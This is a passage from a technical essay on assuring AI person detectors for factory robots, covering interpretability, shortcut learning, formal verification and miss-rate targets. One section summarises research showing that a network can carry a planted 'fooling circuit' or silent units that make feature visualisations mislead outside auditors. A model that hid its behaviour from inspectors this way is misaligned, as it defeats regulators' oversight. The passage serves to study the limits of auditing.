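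Suppose one channel responds to forearms and table legs, and another to forearms and orange cables. A table leg produces activations of 0.9 and 0, a cable 0 and 0.9, and a forearm 0.6 and 0.6. Neither channel alone identifies the forearm, because each responds more strongly to something else. But the two activations add up to 1.2 for the forearm and only 0.9 for the other objects, so a later layer can pick out forearms by adding the channels. An assessor who examined each channel separately would not find an arm detector.

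*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common explanation for polysemantic units, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own combination of units. If so, polysemantic units result from fitting many features into fewer units, and an assessor can't expect a well-trained network to be free of them.

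### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which pixels mattered for one output. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the score for "person" and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. If the highlighted pixels are on the worker's head and arms, the network seems to have relied on sensible features to detect the worker.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculated the maps. This removes what the network has learned, so maps that depend on learning should change. Simple gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. But the maps from guided backpropagation,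 which ignores negative contributions, stayed the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer. An assessor who saw only the highlighted image could easily have approved a network that did no better than chance on new images.

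Later work made the findings about particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the test images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues applied the random-weights test to three detectors and rated how strongly the maps changed. With EfficientDet-D0, all four methods tested scored 7. With Faster R-CNN, the basis of the network in the S2DeMa cell, guided backpropagation scored 1 and a method called integrated gradients scored 5. The researchers judged the changes by eye on 15 detections, so the exact scores mean little, but they suggest that a method validated on one detector may fail on another.

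Saliency maps remain a reasonable debugging tool for anyone who first runs such checks on their own detector. They are harder to use when the detector misses a person, because a map explains a particular output and the engineer has to choose which of the many rejected candidate boxes to explain.

### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation is a way to examine a unit rather than a decision. A program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. The finished image shows the pattern the unit responds to most strongly, perhaps feathers or a wheel.

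Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's builder can fake feature visualisations. They added a fooling circuit, a group of connected units designed to produce a misleading image. A small classifier in the circuit distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49 percent accuracy. For photographs, the circuit passed on the normal response to feathers, and for synthetic images it passed on the response to donuts. The visualisation therefore showed a donut for a unit that detected feathers. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. The researchers conclude that an outside auditor who did not train the network, such as a regulator, can't rely on feature visualisation. This applies to most safety assessors, who are usually outsiders too.

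The method has problems even in ordinary networks from honest suppliers, who would not install such a circuit. Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified Inception network processes photographs of a class and visualisations of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the two differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. The network seems to reach the answer "cat" differently for a real cat than for the synthetic image, so the image is weak evidence of how the network handles real cats.

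Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no refinement of the method can solve this in general, because one can infer almost nothing about a function's other values from its maximum. Two units might both reach their maximum of 1 on the same picture of a worker and their minimum of 0 on the same picture of a floor, so their visualisations would be identical. Yet for a photograph of someone crouching in grey overalls, one could give 0.9 and the other 0.1. The researchers recommend using the method to suggest hypotheses and something else to confirm them.

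### Looking for body parts inside a person detector

Concept-based analysis starts with a concept that a person chooses, such as "arm". An engineer labels arms in a set of images and trains a small model to predict the labels from the activations of one layer, without changing the network itself. At each position, the model computes a weighted sum of the channels and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Because it combines channels, it can find a concept that the network spreads over many units.

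*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) uses concept embeddings to examine how Mask R-CNN and two smaller networks represent legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes. Schwalbe tested whether the networks represent nearby and distant people differently, which could hide a weakness at some distances. The same concept models worked about equally well across three size ranges, so she found no such bias, but the comparison left out people who appeared very small or very large.

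A year later, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, used body-part models to look for missed people. They wrote down the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person, and checked whether the network's output was consistent with its own activations. Let a be the score for a body part at some pixel, and b the score for a person there. In one of their versions, the rule's degree of truth is

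1 − a + ab

If the network's activations indicate an arm with a = 0.9 but its output gives only b = 0.1 for a person, the result is 0.19, and the program raises an alarm. Once the concept models exist, the check needs no labels for the people in the images. A factory could therefore run it on weeks of its own unlabeled video, where an ordinary test could not count misses.

The images that broke the rule most badly revealed specific faults. EfficientDet-D1 missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, for example by an object or the edge of the image, which would matter in a factory where people wear face shields. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people whom an obstacle, or their own limbs, divided into separate parts, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. These findings are among the best arguments for inspection. An average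 score on the same images would have included the errors without showing what they had in common. An engineer who knows that the network misses people with partly hidden faces can collect more such images and retrain it.

The check is much weaker as an alarm for a running robot. With EfficientDet, one setting gave alarms that were correct at least 95 percent of the time but caught only about a tenth of the faulty images. Another setting caught 98 percent of them, with about 60 percent of alarms correct. The published scores suggest that this detector failed on more than half of the test images, so an alarm that always went off would have done nearly as well. The rule also can't help if the network misses a person completely, because a is then 0, the formula gives 1, and the program reports no fault.

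Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the limits of any data-based test, including the need for representative images. The later *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) found that a single concept can split into subconcepts and overlap with others, so one weighted sum may describe "arm" poorly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) does not use human-chosen concepts. It compares a detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision network, and a trained classifier uses the comparison to predict whether the detector has missed a person. This might catch missed people even when the detector's features contain no trace of a limb, but the classifier is also learned, so its own misses have to be measured too.

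### Sparse autoencoders

An engineer can only search for concepts they have thought of. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find concepts that nobody has specified in advance. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training penalises reconstruction errors and non-zero entries. In the example of the two channels, a successful autoencoder would have separate entries for forearms, table legs and cables. Engineers could then try to trace circuits between these entries instead of between polysemantic units.

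Researchers developed sparse autoencoders mainly on language models and have since applied them to vision. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes work in which the entries correspond to object parts, textures and other recognisable attributes. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that changing the entries can steer what an image generator draws, which is evidence that at least some entries affect the output.

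In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in words. For each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary, they looked at the 64 detections that activated it most strongly. One entry responded to hands and was often active when the detector reported a knife or a mobile phone, sometimes in images that contained neither. The detector had apparently learned that hands usually hold something and used them as a shortcut for detecting objects.

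This explanation is plausible, but the images alone don't prove it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of example images doesn't establish that an entry influences the network's answer. To show that it does, the researchers would have to suppress the hand entry and see whether the knife disappears from the network's answer.

Korznikov and colleagues raise a more serious doubt. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many of them four kinds of autoencoder could recover. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best, the kind used in *BlueGlass*, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features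 were common ones. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. These figures may not hold for vision. But if the pattern carries over, it is a problem for safety, because an assessor needs to know about the rare features, such as those for a person lying under a conveyor.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

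The hand and the knife are an example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on something that usually accompanies an object instead of the object itself. The network can score well as long as the test images contain the same pairing.

For years, the standard example was texture. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and had people and CNNs classify them. People mostly classified the images by shape and CNNs by texture. Many researchers concluded that CNNs recognise a cat by its fur, which would be alarming in a factory, where a person's visible texture depends on their clothes.

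Recent studies have largely overturned the conclusion that CNNs are biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture in the images used to test this also filled the background, so the networks received much more texture than shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50, a common CNN, kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept only 28 percent when they cut the images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes, while people kept 76 percent. The same network kept 62 percent when trained with a modern procedure.

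*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems. The original score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 percent and 20 percent. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the original images but 0.49 on images that Kim and colleagues designed to make both cues clear.

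A widely accepted account of how CNNs recognize objects depended heavily on how one set of 1,280 images was made. CNNs do learn shortcuts, but an assessor who reads that a network "uses shape" should ask which experiment showed this and whether a different experiment would give the same result.

### A detector that relies on vests

Suppose a factory trains a person detector on its own video, in which 95 percent of the people wear high-visibility vests. The test set comes from the same video and shows 2,000 people. The detector finds 1,881 of the 1,900 who wear vests, or 99 percent, and 60 of the 100 who don't. Its overall recall is 97 percent, higher than the 91.5 percent that Amaya-Mejía and colleagues measured in their stop zone. But the detector has a 40 percent chance of missing a visitor without a vest.

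Saliency maps might show that most detections depend on the torso. This would hint that the network relies on workers' vests, but it would not prove it, since the torso is also the largest part of a person. An engineer could then train a concept model for "vest", remove that component from the activations, and see whether the person score drops sharply. The simplest check is to film the same workers without their vests. Inspection is useful here because it gives the engineer a reason to run that test, which then shows how serious the problem is.

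Reliance on vests need not be a fault if everyone knows about it. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard vehicle with a laser sensor designed to look for reflective vests. It worked well up to 4 m, and the designers added other methods to detect people without one. The factory's detector is dangerous because its reliance on vests does not appear in any specification.

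Clothing can also cause the opposite error. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three cars with automatic braking towards a dummy at 40 km/h. According to Carrier Management (2025), two of the cars didn't slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, like those on road workers' clothing. An ordinary track test revealed this without anyone inspecting the software, but the cause is still unclear, and finding it is the kind of task inspection would help with.

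### One decision or all of them

Inspection is easiest to justify as a way to improve a detector. It has revealed the problem with hidden faces and the hand shortcut, and engineers remove a systematic failure each time they find and fix such a fault. The design reviews that ISO 13849-1 already requires work in a similar way.

A performance level, however, also applies to images the camera has yet to record. A saliency map explains one decision about one existing image. Concept models and sparse autoencoders describe the network more broadly, but engineers still check them against a finite set of images. Geirhos and colleagues showed how much such a set can miss by adding "silent" units to ResNet-50. These units stayed at zero for every natural image, so the network's accuracy did not change, yet they determined the visualisations for all 512 channels in a layer. The researchers planted the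 units deliberately, but an assessor who studied only the network's responses to photographs would have had no sign that they were there, or of what else might activate them.

Nandigramwar and colleagues accept that no single tool provides full assurance and propose combining several, so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. This should find more faults, but it helps less with those that all the tools would miss for the same reason, such as failures on a pose that appears in none of the images. There is also no way to use the number of faults found to set a limit on the number that remain. Setting a limit on every decision would require a mathematical proof that covers a whole set of possible images at once.

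## What can be proved about a vision network

Formal verification means proving that a program gives an acceptable output for every input in a chosen set. For a neural network, the engineer specifies the set and which outputs are acceptable. A program called a verifier then searches the set for a counterexample, an input that leads to an unacceptable output. If it proves that none exists, the network's outputs are acceptable for the whole set, even if the set is infinite. Such a proof would be valuable to a safety engineer because it rules out a systematic failure instead of estimating how often it happens. But its value depends on the set, which is hard to choose for camera images.

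### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

An early test case was ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and later tried replacing it with 45 small networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Each has 300 units in six layers, and every unit applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

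Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with an algorithm of the same name. In just under eight hours, they proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. After 11 hours, it found a counterexample to a third property, an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and simulations had already revealed that discrepancy. The proofs were the main gain, because no number of simulations can show that a fault doesn't exist.

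The properties were easy to write down because the inputs are physical quantities. "Directly ahead", for example, is a range of angles.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The ReLU units cause the difficulty.

### A network with two units

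Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are 0.5 in the original image and each may change by up to 0.1, so both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the other computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The output is their sum. The engineer wants to prove that the output stays below 0.3.

The quickest method is to work out the range of each number in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2, and the sum can be at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too high to prove the property. It isn't a counterexample either, because no input produces 0.4. The bound is too high because the method assumes both units can reach 0.2 at once, when the first can do so only if x₁ is the brighter pixel and the second only if x₂ is.

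Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. If x₂ is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 0.2. Every input belongs to one of these cases, so the output never exceeds 0.2 and the property holds.

A ReLU unit is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, giving 0. Once the verifier has determined the state of every unit, the problem contains only linear inequalities, which computers can solve quickly. But each undecided unit may double the number of cases, so n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Thirty units can produce up to about a billion, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

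Reluplex avoids most of these cases by postponing the splits. It starts from values that may violate some ReLU rules, repairs the violations one by one, and splits a unit only after several repairs have failed. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

### Bounds made of straight lines

Most leading verifiers now use better bounds so that they need fewer splits. Instead of giving each unit a fixed range, they enclose its output between straight lines. In the two-pixel example, let z be the input of a unit, somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2. Over that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.1. Adding the lines for both units gives

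0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2

The pixel values cancel, which completes the proof without splitting. Unlike the fixed ranges, the lines show that one unit rises as the other falls. Bound propagation carries such lines through the network layer by layer.

In larger networks the lines usually leave some slack, so the verifier combines them with a search called branch and bound. It picks an undecided unit, assumes first that the unit is active and then that it is inactive, and recalculates the bounds for each branch. It drops a branch once the bounds prove the property there, and splits the remaining branches further. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this on graphics processors. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which it adjusts to tighten the bounds. The β stands for multipliers that bring the assumptions about split units into the bounds. According to *Beta-CROWN*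 (2021), this removes the need to solve computationally heavy linear programs, and the bound remains valid if the search has to stop early.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Early progress in verifying image networks was slow. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) described a CNN for handwritten digits as too large for traditional solver-based tools to verify. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) still described scalability as a decisive limit that prevented formal verification of state-of-the-art driving networks.

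That judgement is now partly out of date. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verifiers on the same problems with the same time limits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rank seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank 13, again with α,β-CROWN first. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes each. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second.

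The results of α,β-CROWN on six sets of vision problems varied widely:

| Network | Numbers per image | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small object detector based on YOLO | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
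| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with simplified weights | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The verifier did much better on VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, than on the transformers, which have fewer than 80,000. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The number of units that the permitted changes leave undecided matters more, and some of the VGG-16 problems allowed changes to only one pixel. The researchers who proposed each set of problems also chose its images, and that choice affects the proportions in the table. For example, the developers of α,β-CROWN proposed the 100-class set and left out images that a simpler method could already verify.

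The traffic-sign networks show that high test accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Two of the three classified more than 95 percent of German test images correctly, but small changes in brightness produced most of the counterexamples.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but it can also make the network less accurate on ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained for easier verification on small photographs in ten classes. When the permitted change was 2 of the 255 brightness steps, one network classified 83.5 percent of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer for 66.0 percent. For changes of up to 8 steps, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent. A person detector that lost accuracy on a similar scale would miss more people in ordinary images in exchange for proofs about altered ones.

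Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample; α,β-CROWN gave one. On the transformer problems, ACT reported proofs for all 200, while no other tool managed more than 123. This may be a real advance or a bug. The competition accepts a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and most images with known counterexamples had already been removed from that set, so a wrong proof could go undetected. Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to output proofs that can be checked, which would be much more useful to a safety assessor than a bare "proved".

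### Proofs about bounding boxes

A person detector has to find the person and place the box accurately, and researchers have verified these tasks separately. The YOLO problems in VNN-COMP cover the first task. The property holds if, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still reports the same object with a score above the threshold. A proof rules out a miss within the permitted changes, which is what a cobot needs. However, the images measure only 52 by 52 pixels. Bajrami and colleagues' factory camera recorded more than a hundred times as many pixels, and a worker at the back of the cell might take up only a handful of pixels in an image as small as those in VNN-COMP.

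Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, measure how accurately a predicted box is placed using intersection over union (IoU). This is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. An existing verifier first calculates how far each edge of the predicted box can move when the image changes. Their own method then finds the lowest IoU with the correct box that these movements allow. Moving an edge away from its correct position always lowers the IoU, so the worst box has every edge at one end of its range, and the program only needs to compare a few combinations.

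Cohen and colleagues tested a small CNN on 40 synthetic images of a runway, trying to prove that the IoU stays at 0.5 or above. With noise of up to 0.0004 per pixel value, they proved this for 97.2 percent of the boxes. A simpler calculation that treated the areas in the IoU formula as independent proved it for only 25.0 percent, for the same reason that fixed ranges failed in the two-pixel example. With noise of up to 0.0008, even the better method proved it for only 27.8 percent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness step of an ordinary camera. Uniform changes in brightness were easier, and the method proved the property for 66.7 percent of the boxes at 0.008, or about two steps.

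An IoU of 0.5 is also a loose requirement next to a robot. If the correct box around a worker reaching towards the arm is 1.4 m wide, a predicted box that covers only the half farther from the robot has an IoU of 0.5 and passes, although it ends 0.7 m short of the hand. The runway network always outputs exactly one box, whether or not the image contains a runway, so a proof about the box's position does not cover missed detections.

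Verification of full-sized detectors is less advanced. Cohen and colleagues left YOLO for later work, along with the step most detectors need to remove duplicate boxes. *veriFIRE* (2022), a project on an industrial wildfire detector, notes that academic verifiers may not support the kinds of network used in industry, and that practitioners often rely on testing instead.

### Guarantees from random noise

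Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's units, so it works with networks of any size. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and takes a vote. If nearly all copies get the answer "person", a small change to the original image can't overturn the majority. A theorem gives the size of the change that the vote is certain to withstand. For a yes-or-no question, it is

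R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. R limits the overall change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values.

A total change of 0.58 is small. Spread evenly over all the values in a 640 by 480 colour image, it alters each one by less than a sixth of a brightness step. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1.73, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The network may well withstand larger changes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

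The guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent, because the program estimates p from a sample of noisy copies. It applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network, so a cobot that relied on it would have to process hundreds of noisy copies of every camera image and still stop within tenths of a second. For a detector, the program can replace the vote with the median position of each edge of the bounding box and obtain limits on how far the edges can move.

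### Small changes and meaningful ones

Most of these image proofs concern local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for a particular image and for every image that differs from it only slightly. Researchers took up this property because of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network fail. Specially designed patterns can also defeat person detectors. But workers rarely try to hide from a robot, and factories have more reason to worry about ordinary variation in how people look. A worker who crouches or wears a new suit changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, and local robustness does not cover such changes.

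Enlarging the set of permitted changes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a worker's grey overalls have a brightness of 0.45 and the floor behind them has 0.50. Changing each pixel by 0.05 is enough to make the worker indistinguishable from the floor. A white coat with a brightness of 0.90 differs from the overalls by 0.45, so any set that allows changes large enough to turn the overalls into the coat also includes an image of the empty floor. No correct detector could report a person for every image in that set, so the property would be false however good the network was.

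In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) argue that a large enough set of pixel changes may contain the view from a new angle, but that most of the other images in the set are ones a camera would never record. Covering them all makes the bounds too loose to prove anything.

Another weakness of local robustness is that it only requires the network's answer to stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. If the network misses a crouching worker in the original image, a verifier could prove that it also misses the worker in every slightly altered version. Engineers can prevent this by starting only from images that the network gets right, but the number of such images is finite, and the proofs cover only a tiny region around each one. Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once and succeeded only for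 small networks.

The underlying obstacle is that "person" has no formal specification. According to *Generate and Verify* (2020), engineers can't formally specify meaningful properties of this kind directly on images. They can instead describe the changes in physical terms or prove something about another part of the system.

### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

Some changes to a scene can be described by a few numbers. When a lamp dims evenly, one number describes the change to the whole image, which is why Cohen and colleagues could verify larger changes in brightness than in noise. Camera movement is harder to verify because it changes each pixel differently. Durand and colleagues derive a formula for each pixel's value from the camera's position and angle, then enclose it between straight lines that a verifier can use.

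The program makes sure that the lines enclose the function everywhere by using a limit on how fast the function can change. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.2 at an angle of 0° and 0.3 at 1°, and can't change by more than 0.5 per degree. Its highest possible value in between is (0.2 + 0.3)/2 + 0.5/2 = 0.5. If the program also calculates the value at 0.5° and gets 0.25, the same formula applied to each half gives upper bounds of 0.35 and 0.40, so the value can't exceed 0.40 anywhere in the range. The program keeps dividing the range until the bound is tight enough.

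This method needs flat, unobstructed scenes, such as road signs or runways. A worker isn't flat, but if the camera only turns without changing position, the formula is valid for scenes of any shape. An engineer could therefore try to prove that a detector still finds the people in a set of recorded images after the camera's bracket slips by a degree. The attempt may well reveal faults, because Durand and colleagues found that camera movement exposed systematic weaknesses in some of the networks used in VNN-COMP.

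Proofs about camera movement can still be limited to very small movements. In one VNN-COMP set concerning cameras on indoor robots, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements were on the order of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

A generative model, a network that turns a few numbers into a picture, can learn to produce images of different poses and clothing, which don't follow from a simple formula. The engineer connects its output to the network under test and verifies the two as one large network whose inputs are those few numbers. In one VNN-COMP set, a generator takes the distance to a car and four numbers for the surroundings, and produces an image of the car. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the estimate must be close to the original. Of the 21 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12. For a cobot, the numbers might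 stand for how far a worker is bending, the colour of the overalls and the angle of the light. A proof could then cover every pose from upright to crouching, which no set of pixel changes can do.

Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If its training photographs included nobody in a welding mask, it may have no setting that produces one. The generator might also draw crouching people so that they are easier to detect than real ones. *Generate and Verify* acknowledges that generative models add a statistical component to the analysis. Engineers would have to show by testing that the generated images represent the factory well enough, so part of the assurance gap would now lie in the generator instead of the detector.

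*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) presents another approach, which verifies only the last layers of a driving network developed by Audi and uses machine learning to describe which activations can enter those layers. This makes the problem small enough for exact methods to be practical. Applied to a person detector, the approach might prove that the output reports a person whenever a middle layer's activations indicate an arm. Schwalbe and colleagues could check this only image by image. The indicator for "arm" would still be a learned model, and the proof would not cover a worker whose arm did not register in that layer.

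### Proofs about the controller

The part of a cobot that sets its speed is much easier to verify than the part that finds people. The speed-setting part takes a few physical quantities as inputs, such as distance and speed, as ACAS Xu did, so engineers can set the verifier to check the whole range of possible situations. A group of 12 VNN-COMP problems tests whether learned safety certificates hold in every possible state of control systems described by two to six numbers. α,β-CROWN settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. Sasaki (2026) describes a broader competition in which verifiers analyse how a system with a neural network behaves over time as its actions change its next inputs.

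In Bricher and Müller's cell, an ordinary program slows the robot when a detected person is too close. An engineer could prove that it does so at every possible distance and speed, and could allow for errors in the measured position. But the proof would still hold if the network missed a worker and the robot hit them. Proofs that a robot can always stop in time along its planned path also depend on knowing where people are. All of these proofs rely on an assumed rate of missed people, which engineers have to measure.

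## Measuring missed people against a safety target

Research papers on cobots often report how accurately a network detects people, but few compare its misses with a performance level. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a detector meant to stop a robot arm. The white paper, dated 9 April 2026, comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS, an applied-research institute in Munich. The detector is part of PROTECT, a joint project with Fraunhofer IGCV, a sister institute for production technology. In a hard test, the network missed one person in four. A short calculation in the white paper converts this miss rate into a failure probability below one in 100,000, but it doesn't show that the detector meets its target.

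### A development cycle borrowed from cars

The standards for industrial machinery don't explain how to develop a safety function that learns from data. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Engineers using this method state the safety requirements, collect data, choose the networks, measure their performance and look for ways to reduce the failures they find. They repeat these steps until they have enough evidence for a safety argument, and keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

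The process is a cycle because nobody can fully specify a person at the start, so the engineers have to learn from failures as they discover them. If they can't meet a requirement, the cycle lets them renegotiate it with the other parties. Renegotiating is reasonable when the original target was a guess, but a team could also use it to finish the cycle by lowering its target.

The team's laboratory imitates a production hall with a robot arm in the middle. Workers walk around freely, sometimes carrying toolboxes, and driverless carts called automated guided vehicles (AGVs) bring goods. The arm has to stop for a person but keep working when an AGV passes. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a version with three zones, in which the arm runs at full speed, slows down or stops depending on which zone a person is in.

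From its hazard analysis, the team derived a requirement that forceful collisions between the arm and a person be improbable. The engineers divided this requirement among the parts of the system, and the network had to keep its rate of misses "sufficiently low" within the operational design domain. They took this to mean PL b, or fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour. This is a modest target, since the limit for PL d, which all but small, slow robots need, is ten times lower.

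The team's operational design domain covers the hall's layout, light, dust and temperature, and the people, vehicles and objects that move in it. It includes the usual walking and reaching speeds and a maximum acceleration of 2.0 m/s² for a person. Kurzidem and colleagues treat the training data as the specification of a person's appearance. They expect to extend the domain whenever a failure reveals a condition they had overlooked.

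Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth images from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera may still be visible to another. Publicly available networks detect people and AGVs. A conventional motion-detection program, which uses no machine learning, runs alongside them as a fallback for people they miss because of partial hiding, an odd pose or unusual clothing.

### One person in four

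For the test, the team looked for scenes where people are hard to detect, including scenes with people behind objects or completely covered by their clothing. The test set had 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people. The network missed 1,897 of them, a miss rate of 0.2518. This rate is for the network's raw output, without the motion detector.

Amaya-Mejía and colleagues' system missed only 8.5 percent of people in its stop zone, but that figure isn't comparable with the Fraunhofer team's 0.2518, because the Fraunhofer team chose hard images. For the same reason, the Fraunhofer detector would probably miss a smaller share of people during an ordinary shift than it did in the test. How much smaller depends on how often workers crouch, carry large boxes or wear protective suits, which the test set wasn't designed to reflect.

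A share as large as a quarter is at least easy to measure. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses a standard inequality to work out how many test images a vision network for aircraft needs. If the measured error rate must be within ε of the true rate, except with probability δ, the number of images has to be at least

ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, this gives 26,393 images. By the same formula, 7,532 labelled people give a margin of about 2.2 percentage points. But the formula requires independent samples, and neighbouring frames of the same person are not independent. At 30 frames a second, 2,520 frames is only 84 seconds of video. The team presumably took the frames from many recordings, but the number of different people and scenes matters more than the number of labels.

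### Nine frames in a row

A miss rate of 0.2518 is far above the 0.00001 limit, but Kurzidem and colleagues point out that the robot doesn't have to rely on a single frame. They calculate that a system that combines n frames, and fails only if the network misses the person in all of them, has a failure probability of 0.2518ⁿ. This is 0.000016 for eight frames and 0.0000041 for nine, so they conclude that combining nine consecutive frames satisfies the requirement. They add the condition that the frames must be statistically independent, meaning that the network makes no systematic errors.

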